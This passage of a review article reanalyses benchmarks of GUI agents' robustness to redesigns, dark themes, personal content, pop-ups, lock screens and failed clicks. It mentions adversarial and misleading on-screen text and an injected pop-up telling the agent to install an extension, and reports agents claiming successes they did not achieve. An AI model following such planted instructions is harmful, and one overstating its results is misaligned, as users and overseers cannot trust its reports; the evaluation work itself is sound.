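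The paper reports seven agents, but its result tables list six models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the only end-to-end agent among the six, received only screenshots. The other five are general models that received both screenshots and the accessibility tree. The study included more than 10,000 runs. The table shows average success over all fifteen tasks and omits LLaVA, which never scored above 4%.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
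|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 78% | 75% | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Dark theme | 81% | 69% | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Black and white | 82% | 77% | 42% | 29% | 5% |
| Script font | 84% | 76% | 43% | 23% | 3% |
| German | 79% | 82% | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| Long descriptions | 82% | 78% | 19% | 12% | 14% |
| Misleading descriptions | 79% | 75% | 23% | 7% | 23% |
| Adversarial text | 81% | 75% | 23% | 2% | 10% |

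The two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude, were fairly stable. GPT-4o did slightly better in every altered version than in the default one, and Claude's largest loss was six points. The weaker models had severe problems, but different changes caused them. Kimi-VL lost 90% of its successes in the German version, which didn't affect UI-TARS. UI-TARS lost 88% of its successes under the dark theme.

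Qwen2.5-VL scored highest with misleading descriptions. Most of the gain probably comes from a task that only requires opening a particular app. The agent completed this task in 6% of runs in the default version and 100% with misleading descriptions. On the other tasks, the misleading text raised the share of runs in which it opened an irrelevant app from 3% to 36%. It seems to have opened apps more often when there was more text, and the easy task required nothing else. A higher score under perturbation doesn't necessarily mean an agent understood the screen better.

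Ullrich and colleagues highlight a larger range for Kimi-VL, from 63% in its best app version to 4% in its worst. Those figures exclude the tasks it did not complete in any version. Over all fifteen tasks, the range is 29% to 2%. The exclusion roughly doubles the absolute drop, from 27 points to 59, but the relative drop is about 93% either way.

They also report that success at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 42% to 0% for GPT-4o. In the full results for forwarding a message, however, both agents usually failed even when the app was unchanged. Claude succeeded in 22% of runs in the default version, and six of the seven changes raised that figure, up to 100% with long descriptions. GPT-4o succeeded in 7% of default runs and did best, at 43%, with the script font.

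It is hard to see why longer descriptions would make forwarding a message easier. There were probably few runs per version, since 22.2% could be two successes in nine runs and Claude's 75% in German could be three in four. If those were the counts, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The averages over fifteen tasks are more reliable than the extremes for a single task.

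### Variation within a version and between versions

Some of the spread in any agent's results comes from luck, so Ullrich and colleagues compared two standard deviations. If R₁ to R₈ are an agent's outcomes on a task in the eight versions, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the comparison is between

std(R_v) and std(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R₈).

An agent's outcomes can vary even when it repeats a task in a single version of an app. For UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the variation was more than twice as large when differences between versions were also included.

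Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so random variation between runs on the same version of an app accounts for roughly a quarter of the total variance or less in these three agents. Rerunning a benchmark ten times on identical screens, as some leaderboard entries do, would measure only that part, so a developer could measure an agent's consistency precisely and still not know how it would behave after an app update.

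### A dark theme at one screen resolution

UI-TARS is the most relevant agent here because it is the only one that had to rely on the screen's appearance. It did as well in black and white, in the script font and in German as in the default version. This is decent evidence that it had learned to read screens in general, since it probably trained on few to-do lists in Brush Script.

With the dark theme, UI-TARS never completed the task of deleting a saved place from the map, which it completed in 93% of default runs. Across all tasks, it got stuck in repeated sequences of actions about 2.2 times per run, up from 1.2. It also opened an app unrelated to the task in 50% of runs, up from 5%.

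Ullrich and colleagues suggest that low contrast may be to blame. However, they also ran UI-TARS at three screen resolutions, and those results make contrast an unlikely explanation on its own:

| Resolution | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Script font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% | 64% | 76% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% | 52% | 70% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

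The dark theme uses the same colours at every resolution, yet UI-TARS handled it almost as well as the default theme at the two lower resolutions. Performance collapsed only when the dark theme was combined with a large screen, and the experiment doesn't show why. Someone who tested the dark theme only at 1280 × 720 would have concluded that UI-TARS was robust to it. Lowering the resolution would also have fixed the problem, while reducing performance in the default theme by only about six points.

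In a smaller test with popular web fonts, UI-TARS always succeeded at adding to-do items in Inter, Open Sans and the default font, but only 33% of the time in Roboto, which is much easier for people to read than Brush Script. The test had only three tasks, so the Roboto figure may rest on very few runs. Still, developers can't safely predict which designs will cause trouble from how hard they are for people to read.

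Some of UI-TARS's difficulties may have come from the harness. Ullrich and colleagues wrote a translator for its action format, but they still counted `finished()` and `wait()` among its most common invalid actions. Its invalid actions fell from 2.1 per run to 0.7 under the dark theme, possibly because it less often got far enough to call `finished()`. A mismatch between the agent's actions and the harness could lower its scores in every version of the app, but it wouldn't explain why the agent did so much worse under one theme than the others.

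None of the seven changes deliberately moved a button or replaced one kind of control with another, although longer text can push down what is below it. The main results therefore concern restyling and new content more than redesign. Ullrich and colleagues also tested ten longer tasks that span several apps, but only in the default version.

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet are also old by now, and newer models may not share their weaknesses.

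### Website designs from different eras

Real redesigns also change where things are and how many clicks it takes to reach them. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Five imitate successive eras of the web, based on archived snapshots, and the sixth is a plain baseline layout. Because the sites are reconstructions, the researchers could change the design while keeping the articles, products and tasks identical.

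The oldest encyclopedia design has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. The modern news site hides its search box behind an icon, so an agent has to click the icon before typing. The modern shop shows pop-up advertisements. Shop pages have between 4 and 35 interactive elements on average, depending on the design. People completed about 97% of the tasks in every design, though they got a second attempt at the harder tasks.

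Ishmam and Marino tested small open vision-language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model different views of each page: its code, its accessibility tree, a plain screenshot or a screenshot with numbered boxes (Set-of-Marks). The ranges below run from each model's worst design to its best.

| | Accessibility tree | Numbered boxes | Plain screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.4–27.5% | 2.6–21.4% | 0.3–1.3% |
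| Gemma-3 12B | 15.2–21.7% | 7.4–14.8% | 8.1–10.7% |

They conclude that agents relying on vision are more vulnerable to redesigns. The results for numbered boxes support this, especially for Qwen3-VL, which did worst on the oldest design, but the results for plain screenshots don't. With plain screenshots, Qwen3-VL scored close to zero on every design, so a redesign could hardly lower its score, and Gemma-3 was more consistent than it was with the tree, even in relative terms. These are also general models, so the comparison doesn't test an agent trained to act from screenshots.

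Ishmam and Marino also report a "flip rate", the share of goals that an agent reaches in at least one design but misses in at least one other. For an untrained Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, the rate was 75%. They attribute flips to the designs, but luck can cause them too. Suppose that the design makes no difference and the agent has a 20.4% chance of success, its actual average, on every attempt. With one attempt per design, the expected flip rate is

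1 − 0.796⁶ − 0.204⁶ ≈ 0.75.

Real goals differ in difficulty, which would lower this figure, so the designs may well have caused some of the flips. Repeating the test six times on one design would show how many.

### Training on one design or several

The training experiments in the same paper are more informative. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate successful runs from one design or from several, then tested it on all six. The model took the accessibility tree as input, so it is not an end-to-end agent in the sense used here, but it learned from recorded runs as those agents do.

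| Training data | Design 1 (oldest) | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 (modern) | Design 6 (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design raised the model's score on that design by one point, but the model then succeeded only about half as often on the modern one. An agent trained on recordings of a single design can therefore do worse after a redesign than the same model without that training. The model trained on five designs did almost as well on the unseen sixth as on those five.

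That second result is less clear than it looks, because training on five designs also meant training on about five times as many recordings. It also didn't hold for every model. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before acting scored 29.5% on the sixth design without training and 27.9% after training on the other five.

Having people make new recordings after every redesign would be expensive. Ishmam and Marino had people check a plan for each task on only one design, with the plan worded so that it didn't depend on the layout. GPT-5 then followed the plans on all six designs and produced 757 successful recordings from 768 attempts. GPT-5 also received the expected answers, so this success rate doesn't measure how well it handles redesigns unaided, but it suggests that developers of end-to-end agents could update their training data without much new human work.

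### The same app on different people's phones

The same version of an app can show different screens on two phones because each user has their own chats, playlists and recommendations. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled simulated copies of ten phone apps, including WeChat, Reddit and Spotify, with content for ten invented users. The menus and buttons were the same for every user.

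The thirty kinds of task included opening a post in the home feed and replying to a chat. Each kind had four versions, because the target was either an item that all ten users had or one from the user's own content, and the instruction either named the target or described it indirectly. This made 120 tasks for each user and 1,200 in all. The researchers tested six open models that worked from screenshots alone. Four were trained for GUI use (UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AutoGLM-Phone-9B, MAI-UI-8B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B), and two were general Qwen3-VL models.

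The agents completed between 47.5% and 53.7% of the tasks, but their results were inconsistent across users. MAI-UI completed 53.4% of tasks overall, yet only 25.8% of the combinations worked for all ten users. Slightly more than half of its successes came from combinations that failed for at least one other user.

There is less evidence that some users are systematically worse off than others. Average success ranged from 43.8% for the worst-served user to 53.1% for the best-served. When every user had the same target, the gap was 6.9 points, based on 360 runs per user. If an agent succeeds half the time, the highest and lowest of ten random samples of that size would typically differ by about eight points by chance, or somewhat less given that every user had the same tasks. The gap grew to 13.6 points when the targets came from each user's own content, but those targets may have differed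 in difficulty.

Park and colleagues also divided each task into subgoals and separated the screens that look the same for everyone from those that show personal content. All six agents did worse on the personal screens, by 12 points on average. A common mistake was to open a similar item instead of scrolling further to the correct one, even when the instruction gave its exact title. Part of this gap is probably due to long lists rather than personalisation. On personal screens the agent often has to find one item in a long list, which would be hard even if every user had the same list, while shared screens often require only a tap on a tab or menu.

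Comparing the models with one another avoids some of this problem, because they all faced the same screens. The four GUI-trained models reached 82% of subgoals on shared screens, against 77% for the two general ones. On personal screens, they reached 69% and 67%. Further training of Qwen3-VL-8B on 477 demonstrations had a similar effect:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Shared screens | Personal screens | Tasks completed | Combinations that worked for all users |
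|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.6% | 67.6% | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| After demonstrations | 92.3% | 71.9% | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 94.3% | 77.7% | 64.5% | 27.5% |

The demonstrations mostly taught the model the fixed parts of the apps. They raised its average score but did not make it more consistent across users.

The reinforcement learning targeted that weakness by comparing runs of the same task on two users' phones and rewarding success at the subgoals on personal screens. Training with eight users instead of one raised the final task score by 8.6 points after the same number of rounds, which agrees with the results for multiple website designs. The ten test users were new to the model, but the apps and kinds of task were not. Park and colleagues had also used earlier models' results on those test users to choose which tasks to train on, so the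 gains may be somewhat overstated.

In recordings from real phones, covering 83 people and 102 apps, the six models also did worse, by 4.9 points, on parts that contained text unique to one user. These recordings differ in their tasks as well as their screens, so the personal text may not have caused the errors.

### One control at a time, with newer models

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a small, realistic redesign on recent models. It uses six mock Russian-language websites on which a single setting replaces one control with another. On the rail site, for example, the setting determines whether a traveller picks a date from a pop-up calendar or types it into a field. The instruction and the conditions for success stay the same. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, of which 82 change exactly one control or the colour theme.

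For an agent h and a control w, they define a sensitivity gap,

Δ(h, w) = success on the original tasks − success on their variants,

but the published scores combine originals and variants, so nobody can calculate it from them. The scores do set a lower limit. In its best harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 125 of the 152 tasks. Even if it passed all 65 originals, it must have completed at least 60 of the 87 variants, or 69%. Fara-1.5-9B, which works from screenshots alone, completed 64% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 34%. The weaknesses of UI-TARS may therefore not apply to newer agents of a similar size.

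Separate scores for the variants would help, but Emelyanov and colleagues ran each agent only once on each task. If a control has five original tasks, one lucky run raises the score on them by 20 points.

### The missing pipelines

None of these experiments included a pipeline with its own detector, OCR and planner. GPT-4o and Claude in *OpenApps* resemble one because they received structured text as well as a screenshot, but each was a general model that made every decision itself. Their stability therefore can't be credited to modular design, and comparing it with that of UI-TARS isn't fair either. In another test on simple tasks, GPT-4o succeeded every time with the accessibility tree and 11% of the time without it, in both the default and dark themes. A change of theme leaves the tree mostly untouched, so it should have little effect on an agent that relies on the tree.

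The effect on a pipeline would depend on its parts. A dark theme might not affect a pipeline that uses the accessibility tree, but its effect on one that uses OmniParser would depend on whether the icon detector had trained on enough dark pages. Brush Script would be a problem for OCR, and German labels would be a problem for any hand-written rule that looks for a button named "Save". These predictions are based on how the modules work, and the end-to-end results are a reason to be cautious about them, since few people would have expected UI-TARS to read Brush Script and German without difficulty but fail on a dark screen at one resolution.

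The evidence suggests that end-to-end agents generalise only to a limited extent. UI-TARS handled several visual changes that it had probably seen little of in training, so it wasn't simply replaying memorised screens. But it failed badly on a common interface theme, and the GUI-trained phone agents were only slightly better than general models on personal content. All the end-to-end agents in these controlled comparisons have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones such as Holo3.

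## What happens when the runtime environment changes

An agent can fail in an unchanged calendar app because a notification covers the Save button or the network drops. If end-to-end training generalises as its supporters expect, a model trained on many screens should handle such events without a separate rule for each. Most tests of this idea compare end-to-end agents with general models, and only one of the tests below also includes frameworks.

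### Nine disturbances on the same tasks

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine disturbances, one at a time, to the 369 OSWorld tasks. The agents worked from screenshots alone. The table shows success rates for two end-to-end agents, and the last column gives rates with the paper's own remedy added, explained below.

| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B with remedy |
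|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.21% | 22.38% | 27.80% |
| Pop-up | 10.28% | 15.51% | 21.51% |
| Changed resolution | 11.69% | 14.32% | 12.53% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.31% | 20.36% | 27.28% |
| Subtitle | 22.75% | 19.32% | 26.45% |
| Extra application open | 19.25% | 18.94% | 21.17% |
| Accidental click | 22.54% | 14.44% | 24.37% |
| Windows minimised | 20.84% | 15.19% | 24.51% |
| No network | 22.02% | 19.76% | 23.09% |
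| Login check | 10.48% | 9.42% | 20.15% |
| Mean of the nine disturbances | 18.1% | 16.4% | 22.3% |

Sun and colleagues print slightly higher averages, such as 18.74% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, because they include the clean score.

Pop-ups, changed resolution and the login check each reduced UI-TARS-1.5-7B's successes by more than half. The other effects were much smaller. If its score varies between runs by about 1.5 points, as Agent S3's did, a drop of less than about four points could be due to chance. The drops from the marks, subtitle, accidental click, minimised windows and lost network were all this small. Fifty red stars scattered over the screen barely affected the agent, so it can ignore a lot of visual clutter.

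Robustness to one disturbance didn't imply robustness to another, even within the UI-TARS family. After an accidental click, UI-TARS-72B lost 35% of its successes, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost only 7%. With pop-ups, UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost the larger share. An older 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model also beat UI-TARS-1.5-7B with pop-ups, by 13.09% to 10.28%, although its score without disturbances was eight points lower. The general models in the study scored below 11% even without disturbances, so their losses are weak evidence about design.

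The three most damaging tests need some care, because none of them closely matches the everyday event it represents.

The test program draws the pop-up onto the screenshot instead of opening a real window, so the agent can't close it, and a click on its OK button goes to whatever is underneath. The pop-up can fill a quarter of the screen, and its text is an instruction to click a given point to install an extension. Sun and colleagues present it as an ordinary disturbance without hostile intent, but they took the method from research on attacks, and a chat notification would probably do less harm.

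To simulate a change in resolution, the program halves the width and height of the screenshot but leaves the real screen unchanged. Small text becomes harder to read, and the harness has to double the agent's coordinates before clicking. The published algorithm contains only the resizing step, so a missing conversion in the harness could explain part of the drop in score. The same model lost only about six points in *OpenApps* when the resolution was lowered to 1280 × 720.

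The login test locks the screen before the agent starts. Sun and colleagues gave the general models the computer's password in the prompt, but not the UI-TARS models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the password, dropped only from 8.11% to 7.81%. The UI-TARS results therefore reflect the missing password more than a lack of skill. A locked-out agent can still earn points on the 30 impossible tasks, which make up 8% of the benchmark, by declaring them impossible, and this may account for most of the 10.48% score.

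### Misplaced clicks, misplaced blame and broken starting conditions

Sun and colleagues also read through runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B and describe three kinds of failure. They give examples but don't count the failures, so we don't know how common each kind is.

Visual disturbances led to misplaced clicks. The agent clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was in full view. Some clicks landed beside the target when the screen showed marks or a subtitle. The agent also sometimes worked in the wrong window when a second application was open.

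Events outside the agent's control led it to misjudge its own actions. In one run, the agent was creating a Python file when the test program clicked a random button and opened a menu. The agent turned to the menu and tried to save the file, which did not exist yet. In another, the program minimised every window, and the agent concluded that its own last action had closed the application. In the calendar example, an agent that made this mistake might undo a correct entry because it thought the entry had made the window disappear.

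The agent also acted as if the computer was in working order at the start. It kept trying to load pages without a network connection, and it kept acting at the lock screen without a password. In both cases it needed to stop and report the problem, and locating buttons more accurately would not have helped.

### Training with disturbances and adding an observer

The remedy has two parts. One is further training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B by reinforcement learning, using the method GTA1's developers used for their grounder, which compares several attempts at the same task. Sun and colleagues changed where the attempts take place. The model makes four attempts at each task, and each attempt runs with a randomly chosen visual disturbance. An attempt earns

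r = r_success + r_format,

where r_success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and r_format is −1 if the reply has the wrong format and 0 if it doesn't. If all four attempts fail, the program replaces one with a stored success from earlier in training, so that there is something to learn from.

Mixing the conditions means that training can discourage sensible actions when a badly placed pop-up makes an attempt fail. These errors should partly cancel out over many tasks.

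The other part is an observer, which Sun and colleagues call an onlooker. It compares the screenshots before and after each action, writes a sentence about what changed, and adds it to the agent's history. Before the task starts, it also checks the screen for two faults, a locked screen and a lost network connection. If it finds either, it asks for help, and the agent continues once the fault is fixed.

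With both parts, the clean score rose from 24.21% to 27.80% and the disturbed average from 18.1% to 22.3%. The relative drop shrank from 25% to 20%, entirely because of improvements on pop-ups and the login check. On the other seven disturbances, the average gain was 2.4 points, less than the 3.6 points gained without any disturbance, and the relative drop grew slightly, from 16% to 18%. The score under the resolution disturbance rose by only 0.84 points, although the shrunken screenshot was one of the visual disturbances.

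Some of the clean gain may also come from training on the benchmark itself, since Sun and colleagues took 128 training tasks from their own benchmark. The gain of 3.6 points amounts to only about 13 tasks.

### What the extra module contributes

In Sun and colleagues' ablation, removing either the reinforcement learning or the observer's summaries and checks lowered success under disturbance, so both parts contribute. The main results give some idea of what each one does.

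The gain of 9.67 points on the login check almost certainly comes from the observer, since no amount of practice with subtitles would reveal the password. If the check had caught every locked screen, the score should have returned to the clean level of 27.80%. Assuming that the agent would otherwise score about 10.5%, the check worked on roughly

(20.15 − 10.48) / (27.80 − 10.48) ≈ 56%

of the tasks. It helped much less with the lost network, where the gain was only about one point. This is unsurprising, because a locked screen fills the first screenshot, while a spreadsheet looks the same with or without a connection.

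The 11.23-point gain with pop-ups more likely comes from training, because pop-ups were among the training disturbances and are not on the observer's list of faults. The summaries may also have helped by showing that a click on the pop-up had changed nothing.

The end-to-end agent became more robust partly because its developers made it more modular, which is evidence that code and modules around a model can help it. By default, the observer is the same fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B with a different prompt, which suggests that the model could often recognise a locked screen but did not look for one while working on a task. Larger observers, such as Qwen3-VL-235B, helped more, but Sun and colleagues kept the small one to limit the cost.

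The check also catches only the faults on its list, a weakness that critics of pipelines complain about. The list contains exactly the two starting faults in the benchmark, and a developer would have to add others, such as a full disk or an expired licence, by hand. The summaries don't depend on such a list, so they may handle unforeseen faults better. A researcher could find out by testing the observer on starting faults that are missing from its prompt.

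### Recognising an interruption and responding to it

Static tests show more directly whether agents choose the right response. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song et al., 2025) includes 200 tasks, recorded from people using websites and Windows programs, in which something abnormal happens: a failed action, a login page, a captcha, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a slow page or a lost connection. At each step the agent sees a recorded screenshot and proposes an action, which can be to wait or call for a human. A task counts as a success only if every action and position matches the recording.

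| | Right action, normal | Right action, abnormal | Right position, normal | Right position, abnormal | Success, normal | Success, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 35.36% | 28.88% | 62.33% | 61.77% | 21.61% | 4.73% |
| CogAgent-9B | 33.12% | 23.48% | 54.32% | 44.35% | 14.38% | 2.14% |
| GPT-4o | 56.26% | 55.07% | 1.88% | 1.95% | 0.33% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.99% | 48.54% | 3.03% | 0.98% | 1.32% | 0% |

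UI-TARS and CogAgent, both trained for GUI use, lost about four fifths or more of their successes. UI-TARS still found positions almost as accurately as before, but it chose actions less well. When a login page appeared unexpectedly on the site 58.com, it chose to click the site's name again, which would have led to a loop. GPT-4o chose the right action more often than either specialised agent but almost never found the right place to click. Pairing a planner with a grounder exploits this division of strengths, but Yang and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

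The drop in success probably overstates the effect of the anomalies. The abnormal tasks are different tasks rather than normal ones with anomalies added, so they may be longer or harder for other reasons. Agents are also scored against a single recorded path, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so closing an advertisement in an unrecorded way counts as a failure. A still image of a loading page is also a weak test of delays, because the agent only has to decide to wait, not how long to wait.

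*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead interrupts agents while they use real Android apps. When specified words appear on the screen, the test program opens a dialog or crashes the app, and the agent's response determines what happens next. For example, if the agent accepts a request for location access in a map app, it is sent to the phone's settings and has to navigate back, whereas the app closes if it refuses.

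Each of the 152 tasks ran once with an interruption and once without. Chen and colleagues measure robustness as the share of an agent's clean successes that it repeats when interrupted, and by this measure the two GUI-trained models came last. The published percentages also reveal how many tasks changed in each direction:

| | Clean successes | Interrupted successes | Relative drop | Lost when interrupted | Gained when interrupted |
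|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 15% | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 12% | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 33% | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 22% | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55% | 55 | 5 |

With interruptions, UI-TARS failed 40 tasks that it had completed in the clean run and completed 23 that it had failed. Interruptions are unlikely to have made those 23 tasks easier, so much of the change must be ordinary variation between runs. UI-TARS also had a smaller relative drop than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model. AgentCPM-GUI-8B lost 55 tasks and gained only five, which is strong evidence that interruptions disrupt it.

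In these runs, the harness supplied coordinates from a structured description of the screen, so the general models didn't have to locate buttons visually. Chen and colleagues repeated the test for two models using screenshots alone. Without interruptions, AgentCPM-GUI-8B scored 56.58% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45.33%. With interruptions, AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell to 19.74% and Gemini to 41.33%. GUI training had taught the smaller model to find buttons but not to handle interruptions. Gemini is probably also much larger, so its general ability may matter more than how its developers trained it.

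Agents coped best with interruptions they could dismiss. When a dialog offered a choice such as "Install Now" or "Close", they usually closed it and carried on. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96.15% of the tasks it had completed without interruptions, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed 82.35%. When agents could not dismiss the dialog and had to, for example, install the update and then return to the task, these figures dropped to 41.27% and 9.30%. Tests in which every pop-up has a close button will therefore overstate agents' robustness.

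An agent's own history can also mislead it. After one crash, GPT-4o correctly reopened the app and returned to the search page. It then pressed the search button without retyping the search term, apparently because the history still showed the term as typed. An observer that recorded the crash might have prevented this.

### When clicks fail

A click sometimes has no effect on a real interface, for instance because the page has briefly frozen. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten generated websites with 149 tasks, making clicks and text entries fail at random 35% of the time. Eight general models ran in the same harness, with both screenshots and the page's code as input, so the results don't compare agent designs.

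The models passed about 54% of the checkpoints on the clean sites, 46% when actions failed and 43% when pop-ups interrupted them. People completed everything, but they needed 10.3 steps instead of 7.0 when actions failed. This is close to the 10.8 steps expected if 65% of actions succeed and people simply retry the rest (7.0 / 0.65 ≈ 10.8). The models also had ample room to retry, with a limit of 100 steps.

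In another change, some buttons needed a double click, so retrying a single click was the wrong response. The average fell to 26%, and in about 96% of runs the agent repeated the same action consecutively at least once. In one run, it repeated an action 92 times. Even with the new rule explained on the page, the average reached only 31%. An agent has to recognise whether a click failed by chance or will never work, and these models were poor at this.

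The models were also poor at recognising failure at the end of a task. They reported more successes than they achieved even on the clean sites, and up to 5.3 times as many when the click rules changed. For example, an agent might report that it had saved an appointment that was not in the calendar.

### Frameworks and single models in one test

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes both frameworks and end-to-end agents in the same test. In 16 phone tasks, a call, a crash, a failed operation or an unrelated pop-up interrupted the agent. GUI-Owl-7B, an end-to-end agent, completed two of these tasks on its own and five inside Mobile-Agent-v3, a framework with several cooperating agents. UI-Venus-72B, another end-to-end agent, completed eight on its own, nine with GPT-5.1 as its planner and twelve with Gemini 3 Pro as its planner.

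These results seem to favour frameworks, but Gong and colleagues report no undisturbed runs of the same 16 tasks. The frameworks may simply be better at phone tasks in general. Their scores on the benchmark's 133 other tasks offer a rough comparison:

| | Interrupted tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B alone | 2 of 16 (13%) | 8 of 133 (6%) |
| GUI-Owl-7B in Mobile-Agent-v3 | 5 of 16 (31%) | 13 of 133 (10%) |
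| UI-Venus-72B alone | 8 of 16 (50%) | 15 of 133 (11%) |
| UI-Venus-72B with Gemini 3 Pro | 12 of 16 (75%) | 43 of 133 (32%) |

Mobile-Agent-v3 multiplied GUI-Owl's successes by 2.5 on the interrupted tasks and by 1.6 on the others. Adding Gemini as a planner multiplied UI-Venus's successes by 1.5 on the interrupted tasks and by 2.9 on the others. There is no consistent sign that a framework helps more on interrupted tasks than on others. The Mobile-Agent-v3 comparison is fairer because it uses the same model throughout and doesn't bring in a stronger planner. Mobile-Agent-v3 also tripled the tokens the agent wrote per step.

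Gong and colleagues ran another 20 tasks on a phone and again on a tablet held sideways. Four end-to-end agents together had 14 successes on the phone and five on the tablet. The three frameworks together had 17 and 12. UI-Venus-72B alone went from three successes to one, but with Gemini as its planner it went from seven to six. UI-Venus did the clicking in both cases, so the tablet layout probably made it harder to decide what to do as well as to find buttons. With so few tasks, though, one or two lucky runs could change this comparison.

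The paper concludes that agents are extremely brittle, because most of them completed no task in all five of its versions. Those versions also included a dark theme, an instruction in Chinese and a reworded instruction. But an agent that completes only three of the original 20 tasks can complete at most three in all five versions, so the low figures partly reflect how hard the tasks are.

### Can models tell what changed?

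An observer is useful only if it can work out what happened between two screenshots. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested this on eight recent models, using recordings of people doing office work on Linux. In one task, the model sees the screen before and after a single action and has to identify the action. In the other, it puts three shuffled screenshots in order and may also have to spot one from a different recording.

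Models recognised clicks with an F1 score of up to 0.96, compared with 0.76 for drags. The best model named the exact keys in only 46.4% of keyboard commands. Some changes are barely visible; for example, saving a file may alter a single character in the title bar. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the best at ordering three screenshots from the same recording, with 65.1% correct compared with 8.3% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the unrelated screenshot in up to 97.1% of cases but often put the other two in the wrong order.

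The GUI-trained model, Holo3.1-35B-A3B, recognised actions less well than the leading general models. Its average F1 score across the five types of action was 0.54, against 0.80 for Gemini. It also failed to identify most of the unrelated screenshots. Pillai and colleagues list its OSWorld score as 80.4%, so an agent can complete most ordinary tasks without doing well on this test. Two of the three open general models scored about the same or lower, so the weakness doesn't seem specific to GUI training.

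An agent's last action is known, which makes its task easier, but the next screenshot may not clearly show what that action did. Pillai and colleagues removed every example with this problem, including those in which a notification or a delay got in the way. UI-TARS wrongly attributed a minimised window to its own action in this kind of case, so the scores are probably too optimistic for a computer with such disturbances.

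UI-TARS's training included pairs of screenshots with background changes, but its mistakes in *AgentHijack* show that this didn't reliably teach it to distinguish outside events from the results of its actions.

### Training on real phones

Another approach is to train an agent where the disturbances naturally occur. Many commercial apps block emulators, the simulated phones that most developers use, so agents trained on emulators rarely encounter captchas, expired logins or payment checks. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, Xiaomi's team therefore built a pool of hundreds of physical phones from nearly ten brands, covering 100 popular apps, and used emulators only for apps that run reliably on them.

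Annotators turn failed runs into training data by replaying each one, finding the step where it went wrong, and recording the right action and the reason. A stronger teacher model scores the agent as it works. If the agent keeps repeating an action or leaves the intended path, the teacher takes over and demonstrates how to recover from that point.

In training, the model first imitates recorded actions, then learns by reinforcement from rewards for single steps, and finally practises whole tasks on real or nearly real devices. In the last two stages, it also learns to judge whether it has gone off course and whether it should stop.

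Before a real phone joins the pool, the team logs in to its accounts and deals with likely interference such as permission prompts. Staff can also take control through a browser to renew a login or clear a verification page. The agent therefore trains under conditions that are more realistic than an emulator's but still partly managed.

Xiaomi-GUI-0 completed 72.0% of the tasks on RealMobile, Xiaomi's own benchmark on physical phones, and 78.9% on AndroidWorld, which runs on emulators. UI-TARS-2 had scored 73.3% on AndroidWorld, so Xiaomi's agent completed about six more of the 116 tasks. That gain may come from training on real phones, from the recovery data or from a better starting model. Xiaomi could measure the effect of real phones alone by training the same model on the same number of emulator runs and comparing the two versions on RealMobile.

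## What happens when the task or the software is unfamiliar

Training on real phones prepares an agent for captchas and expired logins, but developers can't record every kind of task in advance. In an unfamiliar program, an end-to-end agent has to rely on skills learned from other software, and its supporters expect those skills to transfer. Supporters of modular design expect an explicit plan or memory to help with tasks the training didn't cover. Researchers have tested both kinds of agent on adventure games and business workflows. On very long office tasks, they have tested mostly general models.

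### Adventure games

*FlashAdventure* (2025) is a benchmark of 34 old browser games, such as detective stories, escape rooms and hidden-object puzzles. The games have few standard buttons or menus, and a clue may become useful long after the player finds it. For example, a player might notice a boy holding a newspaper and later need the paper for a bird cage. When people played the games, they took an average of 251 steps between finding something and using it.

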